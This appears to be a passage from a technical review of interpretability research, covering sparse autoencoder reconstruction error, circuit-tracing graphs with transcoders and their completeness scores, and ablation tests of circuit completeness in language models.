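
In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Smith and Tegmark studied the error vector itself. They used publicly available autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and about 247,000 activations from ordinary text. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of the activations and used the rest to measure $R^2$, the share of the error's variation that the regressions predicted.

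A linear function of the activation predicted 70 to 95% of the token-to-token variation in the squared length of the autoencoder's error. This is roughly what we would expect if the error were a sum of features the autoencoder is missing. Suppose these features have perpendicular directions, and each is either absent from an activation or present at strength $a$. Each feature that is present adds $a^2$ to the squared length, so if a linear readout can detect each feature, a linear readout can also predict the total. Simpler predictors, such as the activation's length or the model's loss on that token, did much worse.

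The tokens that one autoencoder reconstructs poorly are also reconstructed poorly by others. Multiplying a small autoencoder's error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger one's error well. Larger autoencoders therefore reduce the error without much changing which tokens have the most.

Predicting the full error vector is a more demanding test because it requires the direction as well as the length. $R^2$ ranged from 15 to 72% across autoencoders and was lower for those with wider dictionaries or more active latents. The reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the true activations, but this shrinkage can't fully explain why the error was predictable. If the regression had only been undoing the shrinkage, its predictions would have pointed almost exactly along the activations. Their actual cosine similarity with the activations was only about 0.5.

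Engels and colleagues say that about half of the error vector is linearly predictable. Shi and colleagues caution that this figure is an average of $R^2$ over the vector's coordinates, which may differ from the share of the error's total variance that is linearly predictable.

The regression divides the error into two parts. If $\mathbf{B}$ is the fitted matrix, leaving out the constant term,

$$\mathbf{e}(\mathbf{x})=\underbrace{\mathbf{B}\mathbf{x}}_{\text{linear error}}+\underbrace{\mathbf{e}(\mathbf{x})-\mathbf{B}\mathbf{x}}_{\text{nonlinear error}}.$$

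In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, if the number of active latents was held fixed. Nearly all the improvement from a larger dictionary came from a reduction in the linear error. At other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat with dictionary size, although there were too few autoencoders to be sure. The nonlinear error also fell when more latents could be active.

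Engels and colleagues also fitted a power law plus a constant to the unexplained variance at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The fitted curve falls from 31% for a dictionary of about 16,000 latents to 22% for one of about a million, and approaches 18.6% as the dictionary grows. This limit is higher than the level of the nonlinear error, so if both trends continue, some linear error would remain even with an extremely large dictionary.

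An autoencoder's error can be nonlinear in the activation even when the network represents the feature linearly. For example, a single feature's strength might be equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the autoencoder might have the right direction for it but drop the feature whenever its strength is below 0.5. The error then equals the strength below 0.5 and is zero above it. The best straight-line prediction of that error explains 20% of its variance, so the other 80% counts as nonlinear. That nonlinearity comes entirely from the autoencoder's threshold, because the network stored the feature as one number along one direction.

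### Do the two parts differ?

A regression will split any vector in two, even if the split is meaningless, so Engels and colleagues ran three tests. First, they repeated the length prediction separately for each part, across 329 autoencoders. The length of the nonlinear error was notably harder to predict, which suggests that this error contains fewer ordinary features.

They then trained new sparse autoencoders on the linear and nonlinear errors of an existing one, chosen because the two errors were about equally large. The new autoencoder for the linear error left about 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one for the nonlinear error left about 59%. A language model also wrote a description of each new latent and used it to predict when the latent would be active. These predictions were about 5 percentage points more accurate for the linear error. Both differences support the idea that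 the linear error contains more unlearned features, but they are small.

The last test measured the effect on the model's predictions. Replacing an activation with its reconstruction raises the model's loss, and adding back one part of the error should lower it again. Each part reduced the loss roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear error perhaps had a slightly larger effect. The nonlinear error therefore affects the model's predictions and can't be ignored. But adding back any sizable piece of the true activation brings the model closer to its normal state, so this test can't show that the piece contains a variable that later layers use.

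Engels and colleagues also tried to reduce the nonlinear error. They kept the trained dictionary but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, which searches for the best latents separately for each activation. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear error, so a poor encoder is unlikely to be the main source of that error. The limit on active latents could still be the main source, because gradient pursuit used the same number of latents as the original encoder. When an activation contains more features than the limit allows, even an ideal encoder must leave something out.

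Reconstructions of the components feeding into the layer were more helpful, predicting between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error, depending on the component. The reconstruction at the layer itself predicted 50%, but Engels and colleagues warn that this may be misleading because the error is partly a function of that reconstruction.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared general-purpose autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B with autoencoders trained only on clinical text. The clinical ones left a smaller error, and because the reduction was mainly in the linear part, a larger share of the remaining error was nonlinear. This is good evidence that part of the linear error consists of features that a general-purpose autoencoder is too small to include.

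### What the leftover might be

Missing features are the least troubling explanation, since a larger or more specialized dictionary could add them. Shi and colleagues review direct evidence for them. When researchers added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one that had no close counterparts for them, the smaller one's squared error fell by about 10%. On synthetic data with known features, autoencoders recovered frequent features better than rare ones, though a rare feature can still matter a great deal on the inputs where it appears.

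The error may also contain dense structure, meaning information present on nearly every input. A dictionary that allows 50 active latents per token has to use several of them on every token to represent it. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examined dense latents, which are active unusually often, in an autoencoder for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. When the directions spanned by these latents were removed from the activations, a new autoencoder trained on the result had far fewer dense latents. Removing the directions of an equally large set of sparse latents did not have this effect, so the dense latents reflect something in the model. The autoencoders in this experiment did represent the dense structure, but the result makes it more plausible that some dense structure also ends up in the error.

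*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model to explain why a sparsity penalty could drop a complex behavior but keep a superficial sign of it. Suppose a word like "therefore" accompanies reasoning and lies along one direction with strength 1, while the reasoning itself varies along 100 perpendicular directions with strength 0.1 each, so both have the same total squared length. With an L1 penalty of $\lambda=0.4$, the calculation above keeps the word at strength 0.8 and sets all 100 reasoning coordinates to zero. Adding latents would not help, because the dictionary in this example already contains every necessary direction. Real reasoning may not be spread out so evenly, but if it is, the error could contain more of the information an auditor wants than the latents do.

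Curved structure is another possible source of reconstruction error. Shi and colleagues describe circular arrangements of the days of the week and the months in several language models. If an activation lies on a circle and a dictionary may use only one of 12 evenly spaced directions at a time, the dictionary leaves an average of 2.3% of the variance unexplained. With 24 directions the figure falls to 0.6%, and it approaches zero as more are added. If two latents may be active together, four directions are enough to reconstruct the whole circle. Curvature can therefore make a dictionary inefficient, but as Shi and colleagues also note, it doesn't by itself produce an error that stays constant as the dictionary grows.

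The remaining explanation is that the autoencoder itself creates the error, through shrinkage, thresholds and dead latents, which are latents that have stopped activating. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead when they took no precautions, and reduced this to 7% in their largest autoencoder.

These explanations can all be true at once, and the linear split can't fully separate them. Engels and colleagues model the error as a mixture of unlearned features, dense structure and error that the autoencoder introduces. Shi and colleagues explain that these estimates assume the introduced error isn't linearly predictable. Shrinkage violates that assumption to some degree, because a feature that is always reconstructed 10% too weakly leaves a linearly predictable error. The overall picture seems reasonably solid, but I wouldn't rely much on the exact share for each source.

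### The dispute over unusually harmful errors

In 2024, autoencoder errors briefly appeared to affect a model's output far more than their size could explain. In *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, Gurnee (2024) replaced activations in GPT-2 small with either their reconstructions or random vectors at the same distance from the original activations, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. At every layer, reconstructions changed the probabilities about 2 to 4.5 times as much as random vectors did in KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

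Rescaling the original activation to the reconstruction's length had almost no effect, so shrinkage didn't cause the gap. The gap also persisted when Gurnee replaced the activation at a single token, so it didn't come only from errors accumulating over many tokens. If the result held up, autoencoders were systematically missing directions that mattered more than most.

Gurnee also mentioned a less alarming explanation, which is that random vectors might be a bad comparison. Real activations vary a lot along some directions and very little along others. A random change falls mostly on directions that the network rarely uses, so it may do little damage for its size. A reader of the post suggested another benign explanation, that the autoencoder might find the true feature directions but get their strengths slightly wrong. Its errors would then lie along the directions to which the model is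 most sensitive.

Later experiments supported the explanation that autoencoder errors had looked unusually harmful because of what they were compared with. Researchers first tried moving an activation toward another real activation, but Lee (2024) pointed out that this made the direction of change depend on the original activation. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) corrected this flaw with a baseline that Engels and colleagues describe as a change along the difference between two random activations. Compared with this baseline, the autoencoder errors were no longer unusually harmful.

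This largely settles the narrow dispute, at least for GPT-2. The errors are no worse than realistic changes of the same size, but they can still be large and do a lot of harm. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with their largest autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute.

### What the error does in one computation

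Average loss doesn't measure what the error contributes to any particular behavior. In *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues studied how Gemma 2 2B predicts the verb after phrases like "The girls that the assistants hate", where the verb has to agree with "girls". In a circuit built from autoencoder latents, the errors in the residual stream appear as separate error nodes, which experimenters can remove like any other component.

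The researchers replaced the autoencoders' errors at the last token with their averages in every layer except the last two. Performance fell to 0.13, on a scale where the intact model scores 1 and a model with every node of the circuit replaced by its average scores 0, so the errors were clearly essential to the circuit. The researchers suspected that later layers were using the errors to compute whether the subject was plural, a feature that the autoencoders could represent.

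If so, restoring the later feature by hand should make up for leaving the errors out. Restoring this single feature was not enough, but restoring about 25 features in layers 18 and 19 to their normal values brought the score back to between 0.75 and 0.85. Much of the errors' influence therefore seems to pass through features that the autoencoders capture a few layers later. Someone who looked only at layer 18 would see a sensible plural feature but little indication of how the network had computed it.

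Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues propose that the network builds such features over several layers, and that an autoencoder trained on one layer misses the partly built versions. They acknowledge that ordinary missing features could also explain the results, though it would be odd for a dozen autoencoders in a row to miss them in such a common task. They could not test their proposal properly because the multi-layer dictionaries they tried to train had too many dead latents.

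A reader suggested a simpler explanation. Removing the error might produce activations unlike any that the later layers normally receive, and this alone might make those layers fail. But when the researchers copied in the errors from a sentence with the other kind of subject, the model shifted toward the other verb form, so the errors must carry some information about the particular sentence. Both effects could be present, and repeating the restoration separately for linear and nonlinear error would help distinguish them.

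In the same study, Hua trained linear classifiers to detect properties such as whether a statement was true. When fitted by logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, the classifiers were most accurate on the full activation. An earlier, less reliable fitting method had made them more accurate on the error than on the full activation. Higher accuracy on the error can therefore result from the fitting method, and doesn't by itself show that the error holds information in a cleaner form.

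### Reconstruction quality and behavior

Researchers often use reconstruction quality as a proxy for how much a dictionary has captured. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) use it to measure completeness, meaning that every meaningful concept has a latent, but they state that their criteria are necessary and not sufficient for causal use. Causal completeness depends instead on how the unmapped part affects the outcome, and a vector's variance is a poor guide to that effect.

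Shi and colleagues review examples of high-variance activity that barely affects a model's behavior and low-variance activity that affects it strongly. At one site in a language model, the direction with the most variance had almost no effect on behavior after the first token, yet a standard autoencoder used 593 latents to represent it. An autoencoder trained to preserve the model's output used two. In another experiment, researchers used directions that affect which words the model produces to isolate a small component of the vectors representing concepts, typically 6 to 7% of their variance. Swapping this component between two concepts put the new concept among the top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped everything else. It isn't known whether ordinary autoencoders capture the small component, but one could miss all of it and still explain more than 90% of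 the variance.

Latents can be misleading even when the reconstruction is perfect. Suppose one latent detects words beginning with S and another detects the word "short". The sparsity penalty favors a dictionary in which only the second latent is active on "short" and encodes both the word and its first letter, because one active latent incurs a smaller penalty than two. This is called absorption, and it can't be detected from the reconstruction error. In an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a latent for words beginning with S did not activate on "short", and the model relied on the more specific latent to identify that word's first letter. An abstraction that used the S latent as its first-letter variable would therefore omit a cause that the dictionary had reconstructed.

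Ma, Mei and Sala (October 2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested whether better reconstruction comes with better predictions about groups of features. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents, removed different subsets of them, and recorded how the model's behavior changed. They then tried to predict the effect of removing a subset by adding up fitted effects of the individual latents. They call the share of the variation that this sum leaves unexplained the additivity residual. They left the reconstruction error in place throughout.

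One experiment compared six autoencoders at the same site in Gemma-3 1B, using 1,800 measurements for each of three behaviors. Unexplained variance had almost no relation to how often the sum of the features' separate effects got the direction of a change wrong, with rank correlations between $-0.11$ and $-0.01$. For the additivity residual, the correlations were between 0.27 and 0.43. Some of that advantage is built in, because the residual and the mistakes both measure how badly the same sum predicts, but this overlap doesn't explain the near-zero correlations for unexplained variance. In this small comparison, the accuracy of an autoencoder's reconstruction was almost no help in judging whether the joint effect of its features could be predicted.

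## Unexplained inputs in traced circuits

Marks and colleagues traced circuits of autoencoder latents for verb agreement, and Shi and colleagues report that removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the model. Circuit tracing, a method that researchers at the AI company Anthropic published in 2025, measures how much each step of a circuit depends on error, which the earlier result does not show. The method represents the computation behind one prediction as a graph, in which the unexplained part of each layer's output appears as a separate input.

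### From a network to a graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, start by training a transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so its features describe a step of computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

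$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}_{enc}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\right),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le\ell}\mathbf{W}_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}.$$

Here $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $\mathbf{a}^{\ell}$ holds the strengths of that layer's features, and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$ is the prediction of the true MLP output $\mathbf{y}^{\ell}$. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with about 88 active on an average token, and a reconstruction error of 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token, and an error of 21.7%.

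Substituting these predictions for the MLP outputs gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on half the prompts in a set that excluded very easy ones. Small errors accumulate because earlier errors distort the input to later features.

To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original network on the prompt, record the error $\mathbf{y}^{\ell}-\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$ at every layer and token, and add it back as a constant. They also freeze each head's attention pattern, which is the set of weights that determines how much the head reads from each token, along with the divisors that the network uses to rescale the residual stream. One feature's direct effect on another is then linear. If a source feature $s$ has strength $a_s$ and the connection to a target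 $t$ has weight $w_{s\to t}$, the edge between them is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

and the edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold.

The graph contains the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible outputs and the error nodes. An error node has edges going out but none coming in, so a cause can't be traced back past it. The 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph for this prompt runs from features for each word, through features for its first letter, to features for saying "DAG".

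### An exact match by construction

The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original network. This sounds like strong evidence for the features, but it follows from the identity

$$\mathbf{y}^{\ell}=\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}+\left(\mathbf{y}^{\ell}-\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}\right),$$

which holds for any prediction at all. A transcoder that always predicted zero would match just as well, with the entire MLP output counted as error. Exact agreement therefore shows nothing about completeness.

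The match also holds only for one prompt, because, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains, the error terms are specific to the input on which they were recorded. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point but can differ from it elsewhere.

### Two scores on a small graph

A more informative measure is how much of the influence on the output comes from error nodes. To calculate it, one takes the absolute value of every edge weight and rescales the weights into each node to sum to 1. Every path traced backward from the output then ends at either a prompt token or an error node. The replacement score is the share of influence that comes from prompt tokens. The completeness score averages the share of each node's direct input that doesn't come from error nodes, weighting each node by its influence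 on the output.

Suppose the output takes 0.8 of its input from one feature and 0.2 from error, and the feature takes 0.75 from the prompt and 0.25 from error. Only one path leads all the way back to the prompt, so

$$\text{replacement}=0.8\times0.75=0.60.$$

For the completeness score, the feature has weight 0.8. The output also needs a weight, and the pruning code in *Circuit Tracing* uses the output's probability. With a single output of weight 1,

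$$\text{completeness}=\frac{1\times0.8+0.8\times0.75}{1+0.8}\approx0.78.$$

The completeness and replacement scores differ more on longer paths. If a path has five steps and a tenth of each node's input comes from error, completeness is 0.90 but replacement is $0.9^5\approx0.59$.

Shorter paths probably explain most of the advantage of cross-layer transcoders over per-layer transcoders, whose features each write to only one layer. Ameisen and colleagues compare the two on a representative prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". The cross-layer graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, and the per-layer graph scored 0.78 and 0.37. On a different prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer one. If those lengths are typical, path length alone could produce nearly the whole gap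 in replacement, since $0.80^{2.3}\approx0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7}\approx0.40$.

Shorter paths are an improvement only if they match the network's computation. For "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph has a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph merges into features in layer 1. The per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, which the cross-layer graph can't show. If the network works this way, the cross-layer graph describes the mechanism less accurately despite its better replacement score.

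Another problem is that taking absolute values hides cancellation. Suppose some features push an output up by 4, others push it down by 4, and an error node pushes it up by 2. The error supplies a fifth of the total absolute influence, so the output node counts as 80% explained. But the features cancel, so the entire net effect comes from the error.

### The cost of pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so researchers remove the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues count the removed nodes as error when they score a pruned graph. For another invented acronym, completeness fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.83 with 137, 0.70 with 55 (the default setting) and 0.58 with 27.

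Pruned features and reconstruction error both lower the score, but researchers can restore a pruned feature to examine it. *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts circuit tracing to diffusion models, therefore represents the two separately, using "truncation-error" nodes for features that the tracing procedure did not follow further. In a joint replication by five organizations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found it best to get sparsity from both transcoder training and pruning. They recommend training a transcoder with about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the excess.

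The diagrams that people read are even smaller, because researchers select the interesting parts of a pruned graph by hand and group similar features. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score these diagrams, because they often omit dull but necessary features, such as one that indicates that the prompt is a math problem. A good score for the full graph therefore doesn't apply to the diagram.

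### When error nodes block the trail

Some graphs explain almost nothing about the step of interest. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a partly misspelled request, written in scrambled capitals, for an Office macro that searches for passwords. The model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the researchers could see features related to refusal but could not trace what had activated them.

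They did not find this very surprising, since transcoders should do badly on text unlike their training data. It is still a serious limitation for safety work, because people trying to get around a model's safeguards often use unusual text. Lindsey and colleagues report that in many other cases, too, error nodes are too common for them to trace the important circuits.

Better transcoders can raise replacement and completeness scores. The architecture in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which lets the number of active features vary between layers, scored highest on both among four architectures tested on 100 prompts. But a transcoder can match the network's output more closely without raising these scores. When Lindsey and colleagues further trained GPT-2 transcoders to match the model's predictions, the KL divergence between the replacement and the original fell from 0.33 to 0.20. The replacement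 score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, found a similar mismatch in long conversations. They trained autoencoders on the average activation over a conversational turn, so a graph can have one node per feature per turn instead of one per token. A nested version reconstructs both the average and the individual tokens. On 300 conversations with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the nested autoencoders scored highest on both measures, even though they reconstructed individual tokens slightly less accurately than ordinary per-token ones. The per-token autoencoders scored second and the purely turn-averaged ones third.

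Both scores also rose as conversations became longer. Der and colleagues suggest that longer conversations might spread the computation over more features, but they did not test this. Over the same range, the graph's edges became worse at predicting the effects of changing a feature. A graph with a higher score can therefore be less accurate, at least across conversations of different lengths.

### Attention and inactive features

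Frozen attention patterns leave gaps in an explanation that, unlike those at error nodes, are not marked in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. In the graph for its answer, "B", the main contribution came from a feature active on tokens following "(b)". The graph did not show how the model had recognized 1945 as the right year, because it did so through attention. A separate investigation found three features that are active on correct options, and interventions showed that they were crucial. How these features direct attention to the right option remained partly a guess.

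For repeated text like "ABABA", a graph can show that the model copied an earlier word, but not why an attention head attended to that word. In the graph for the acronym example, "National" has almost no influence on "DAG", and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects attention patterns.

Neither score penalizes this omission, because the frozen patterns are part of the edge weights. A graph built from all of a model's MLP neurons has no reconstruction error. Its replacement score is therefore 1.0 (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*), even though the attention patterns are still unexplained.

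Explaining an attention pattern is harder than explaining an MLP feature because a head compares features at one token with features at another that it might attend to. If 100 features are active at each token, there are 10,000 feature pairs for a single head and a single pair of tokens. Lindsey and colleagues mention an extension of the method that handles attention, but nobody had reproduced it on an open model at the time of their report.

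Changing the network can reduce the number of possibilities. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) used extra training to make a model's attention sparse, then identified which heads carried the influence between features. Over ten pruned graphs, accounting for 90% of that influence took 16.1 times fewer pairs of token positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in ordinary GPT-2. This makes it much easier to see where information moved. The result doesn't explain why the remaining heads attended where they did, and it describes the retrained model, which may work differently from the original.

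Traced circuits can also omit inactive features that matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. If the model invents facts about someone, the important event may be that the "can't answer" features stayed off, but a graph of only active features has no node for them. Ameisen and colleagues found the missing features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looking at features active on either one. This works when the experimenter already suspects what should have happened. Searching tens of millions of inactive features without such a suspicion is an unsolved problem, according to the same paper.

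### Are the steps the network's own?

A transcoder could perfectly predict every MLP output in its training data and still compute those outputs differently from the MLP. To test for this, Ameisen and colleagues changed a feature early in the 18-layer model, made the corresponding change in the local replacement model, and compared how the two models' activations shifted at each later layer.

One layer after the change, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction, and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew substantially from layer to layer, especially in the size of the shift. Larger dictionaries matched the direction no better and the size less well. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen divisors cause much of the mismatch in size, because the real network rescales its stream when the stream grows and the local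 replacement does not.

The test is lenient in one respect, because the researchers also froze attention in the original model, so the comparison leaves out any effect that a change would have had through attention. In another test, they removed features one at a time on 20 prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effects on later features and the graph's predictions. That is fairly good for a tool that suggests hypotheses, but direct effects are nearly guaranteed to match the predictions when attention is frozen, so the test is informative because it includes indirect effects.

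Their steering experiments are also consistent with a large unexplained remainder. Setting a feature to zero often wasn't enough to change the output, so the researchers had to set it to a negative multiple of its original strength. They suspect that such interventions capture only part of the mechanism.

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the mechanisms more directly, using the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how each output responds to a tiny change in each input. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the Jacobians of the MLP layer and its transcoder had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Features that closely copied a single neuron accounted for nearly all of this similarity. The remaining features reached about 0.05 by themselves, so although they helped predict the layer's output, they barely reflected how it responds to small changes. The comparison did not cover larger interventions, under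 which the layer and transcoder might still agree.

They also found preliminary evidence against cross-layer connections. In two small cross-layer transcoders, the more a feature relied on writing to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron. This fits the Copenhagen example, but a feature that resembles no single neuron could still represent a real combination of neurons.

### How the error moves under intervention

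A local replacement model holds its error nodes constant. In the network itself, the error depends on the activation, so changing an earlier feature usually changes the error at later layers. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) measured this change with TopK autoencoders at neighboring layers of two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M.

A small example shows why the error can move a long way. Suppose an autoencoder has two latents with perpendicular directions and keeps only the stronger one. The activation $(1.00,\,0.99)$ has the reconstruction $(1.00,\,0)$ and the error $(0,\,0.99)$. If an intervention lowers the first coordinate by 0.02, the second latent becomes the stronger one:

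| | Activation | Reconstruction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $(1.00,\,0.99)$ | $(1.00,\,0)$ | $(0,\,0.99)$ |
| After | $(0.98,\,0.99)$ | $(0,\,0.99)$ | $(0.98,\,0)$ |
| Length of the change | $0.02$ | $1.41$ | $1.39$ |

The activation barely changes, but the reconstruction and the error both change by large amounts that almost cancel. Adding the new reconstruction to the old error gives $(0,\,1.98)$, which is far from both the old and the new activation.

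Such switches are common. When Li set one latent to zero, the set of active latents at the next layer changed in 74 to 89% of cases, depending on the pair of autoencoders. The decoded change from the latents that switched on or off was, at the median, 1.25 to 1.72 times as long as the actual change in the activation. A change in the error canceled the excess.

Standard attribution graphs don't predict these switches because they keep the original set of active latents. Li's alternative selects the latents again after the predicted change. On one pair of autoencoders, this reduced the median error in the predicted latent strengths from 74% of the true change to 12%. But the better predictions of the latents gave worse predictions of the model's behavior. Li inserted each set of predicted latents into Pythia-70M, kept the error at its old value, and measured the effect on the model's preference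 for the correct verb form. The average mistake was 0.285 with the improved latents and 0.146 with the standard ones, compared with 0.237 when predicting no change.

Some of an error node's content therefore compensates for the autoencoder's choice of latents, so the node is not just a missing feature that acts independently of the others. Holding the latents at new values while keeping the old error may put the network in a state that no input would produce, so we should be careful about including such states among the changes that the completeness condition permits. How far this applies to circuit tracing is unclear. With an autoencoder that has no sudden cutoff, the switching latents' contribution was only about 5% as long as the activation's change. The JumpReLU function in cross-layer transcoders does have a sudden cutoff, but Li measured only TopK and ReLU autoencoders.

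### Tracing circuits through neurons

Building graphs from the network's own neurons avoids reconstruction error, but researchers had largely given up on this because neuron circuits seemed far too big. According to Shi and colleagues, in the study of verb agreement in Pythia-70M by Marks and colleagues, about 100 latents explained most of the behavior, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half.

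Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that such comparisons were wrong to use the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, where the layer has already mixed its neurons together. In Llama 3.1 8B, using the neurons before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. About 200 neurons, chosen with a better method for estimating each neuron's influence, reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb form, and removing them eliminated nearly all of the preference that depended on MLP neurons. Arora and colleagues ran these checks on the original network, so the result doesn't depend on a replacement model. But they froze attention patterns when estimating influence, and verb agreement is a simple task.

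Neurons also have drawbacks. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept between 10 and 100 neurons per token. Their replacement scores were lower than with Gemma Scope, a public set of transcoders from Google, but not lower than with the TopK transcoders they tested. The neurons' strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder features, but their weaker activations more often mixed unrelated meanings. Transcoders were also much better at representing specific two-word phrases.

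The two approaches overlap. In late layers, features that copy a single neuron made up over half of all feature activations in most of the transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined. They also found that some transcoder features copied the neurons that Feucht and colleagues had identified as responsible for addition in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. Removing these features' contributions reduced accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. Removing less closely matched features that wrote to the same part of the activation had no strong effect.

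## Testing completeness by ablation

Ablation can measure how much a proposed explanation leaves out. Llama-3.1-8B could still answer some addition questions without the features that Shabalin and Piotrowski removed, so other parts of the network may contribute to addition too. But the score depends on which parts the experimenter removes, what replaces them and what counts as a good result, and changing these choices can turn an excellent score into a terrible one.

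### Keeping the circuit and ablating the rest

The simplest test checks whether a circuit is sufficient, meaning it can produce the behavior by itself. Wang, Variengien and colleagues used this test in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) to study how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. They proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others turn attention away from it, and a final group copies the remaining name to the output.

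The test replaces everything outside a circuit $C$ according to a chosen rule and measures the circuit's performance $F(C)$ on a set of prompts. Here $F$ is the score for the correct name minus the score for the other name, averaged over prompts. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. These averages preserve information about grammar but not about which name appears twice. The intact model $M$ had $F(M)=3.56$, and the circuit reached 3.10, or 87% of that.

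However, the experiment left every MLP layer running, and the model can't do the task at all if all the MLPs after the first are ablated. The 87% therefore reflects the 26 heads plus the MLP layers, whose role the study did not explain.

The less complete of two circuits can also score higher. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one that lacked backup heads and some of the heads that make the correct name less likely. The simpler circuit came within 0.1 of the model's performance, and the full circuit within 0.46. The errors from omitting helpful and harmful heads may have canceled out.

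Circuit researchers usually call this score faithfulness. To measure it, they change the rest of the network and check whether the outcome stays the same, so it is also relevant to the completeness condition. But they try only one replacement, and the heads in the circuit recompute their outputs from altered inputs, whereas the condition holds those outputs fixed.

### Two measures of what is missing

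A circuit can be sufficient and still omit a second path that does the same job. To find such paths, Wang and colleagues remove the same components from the circuit and from the whole model. For a set $K$ of components in the circuit, the incompleteness score is

$$\left|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)\right|,$$

and it should be small for every $K$. Suppose that either of two identical paths can produce the answer and the circuit contains only one. If $K$ is that path, the circuit has nothing left, but the model still answers correctly through the other path, so the score is large.

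Later researchers have often used a simpler measure, removing the whole circuit from the model and checking whether the behavior collapses. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use this measure in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They cite earlier work that found the incompleteness score unreliable when researchers sample too few sets $K$.

If we could try every $K$, the incompleteness score would cover both of the other tests. An empty $K$ gives the sufficiency test, and $K=C$ gives the removal test. The sets in between can reveal gaps that both of these extremes miss. Consider a network that answers correctly when $b$ works and at least one of $a$ and $d$ works:

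$$\text{correct}=b\wedge(a\vee d).$$

Let $F$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Circuit | Circuit alone, $F(C)$ | Model without the circuit, $F(M\setminus C)$ | Largest incompleteness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\{b\}$ | 0 | 0 | 1, at empty $K$ |
| $\{a,b\}$ | 1 | 0 | 1, at $K=\{a\}$ |
| $\{a,b,d\}$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Removing any of these circuits destroys the behavior, so all three pass the removal test, including $\{b\}$, which can't produce the answer. The circuit $\{a,b\}$ is also sufficient. We can detect that it omits $d$ only by removing $a$ and leaving $b$ in place, because the model then uses $d$ instead.

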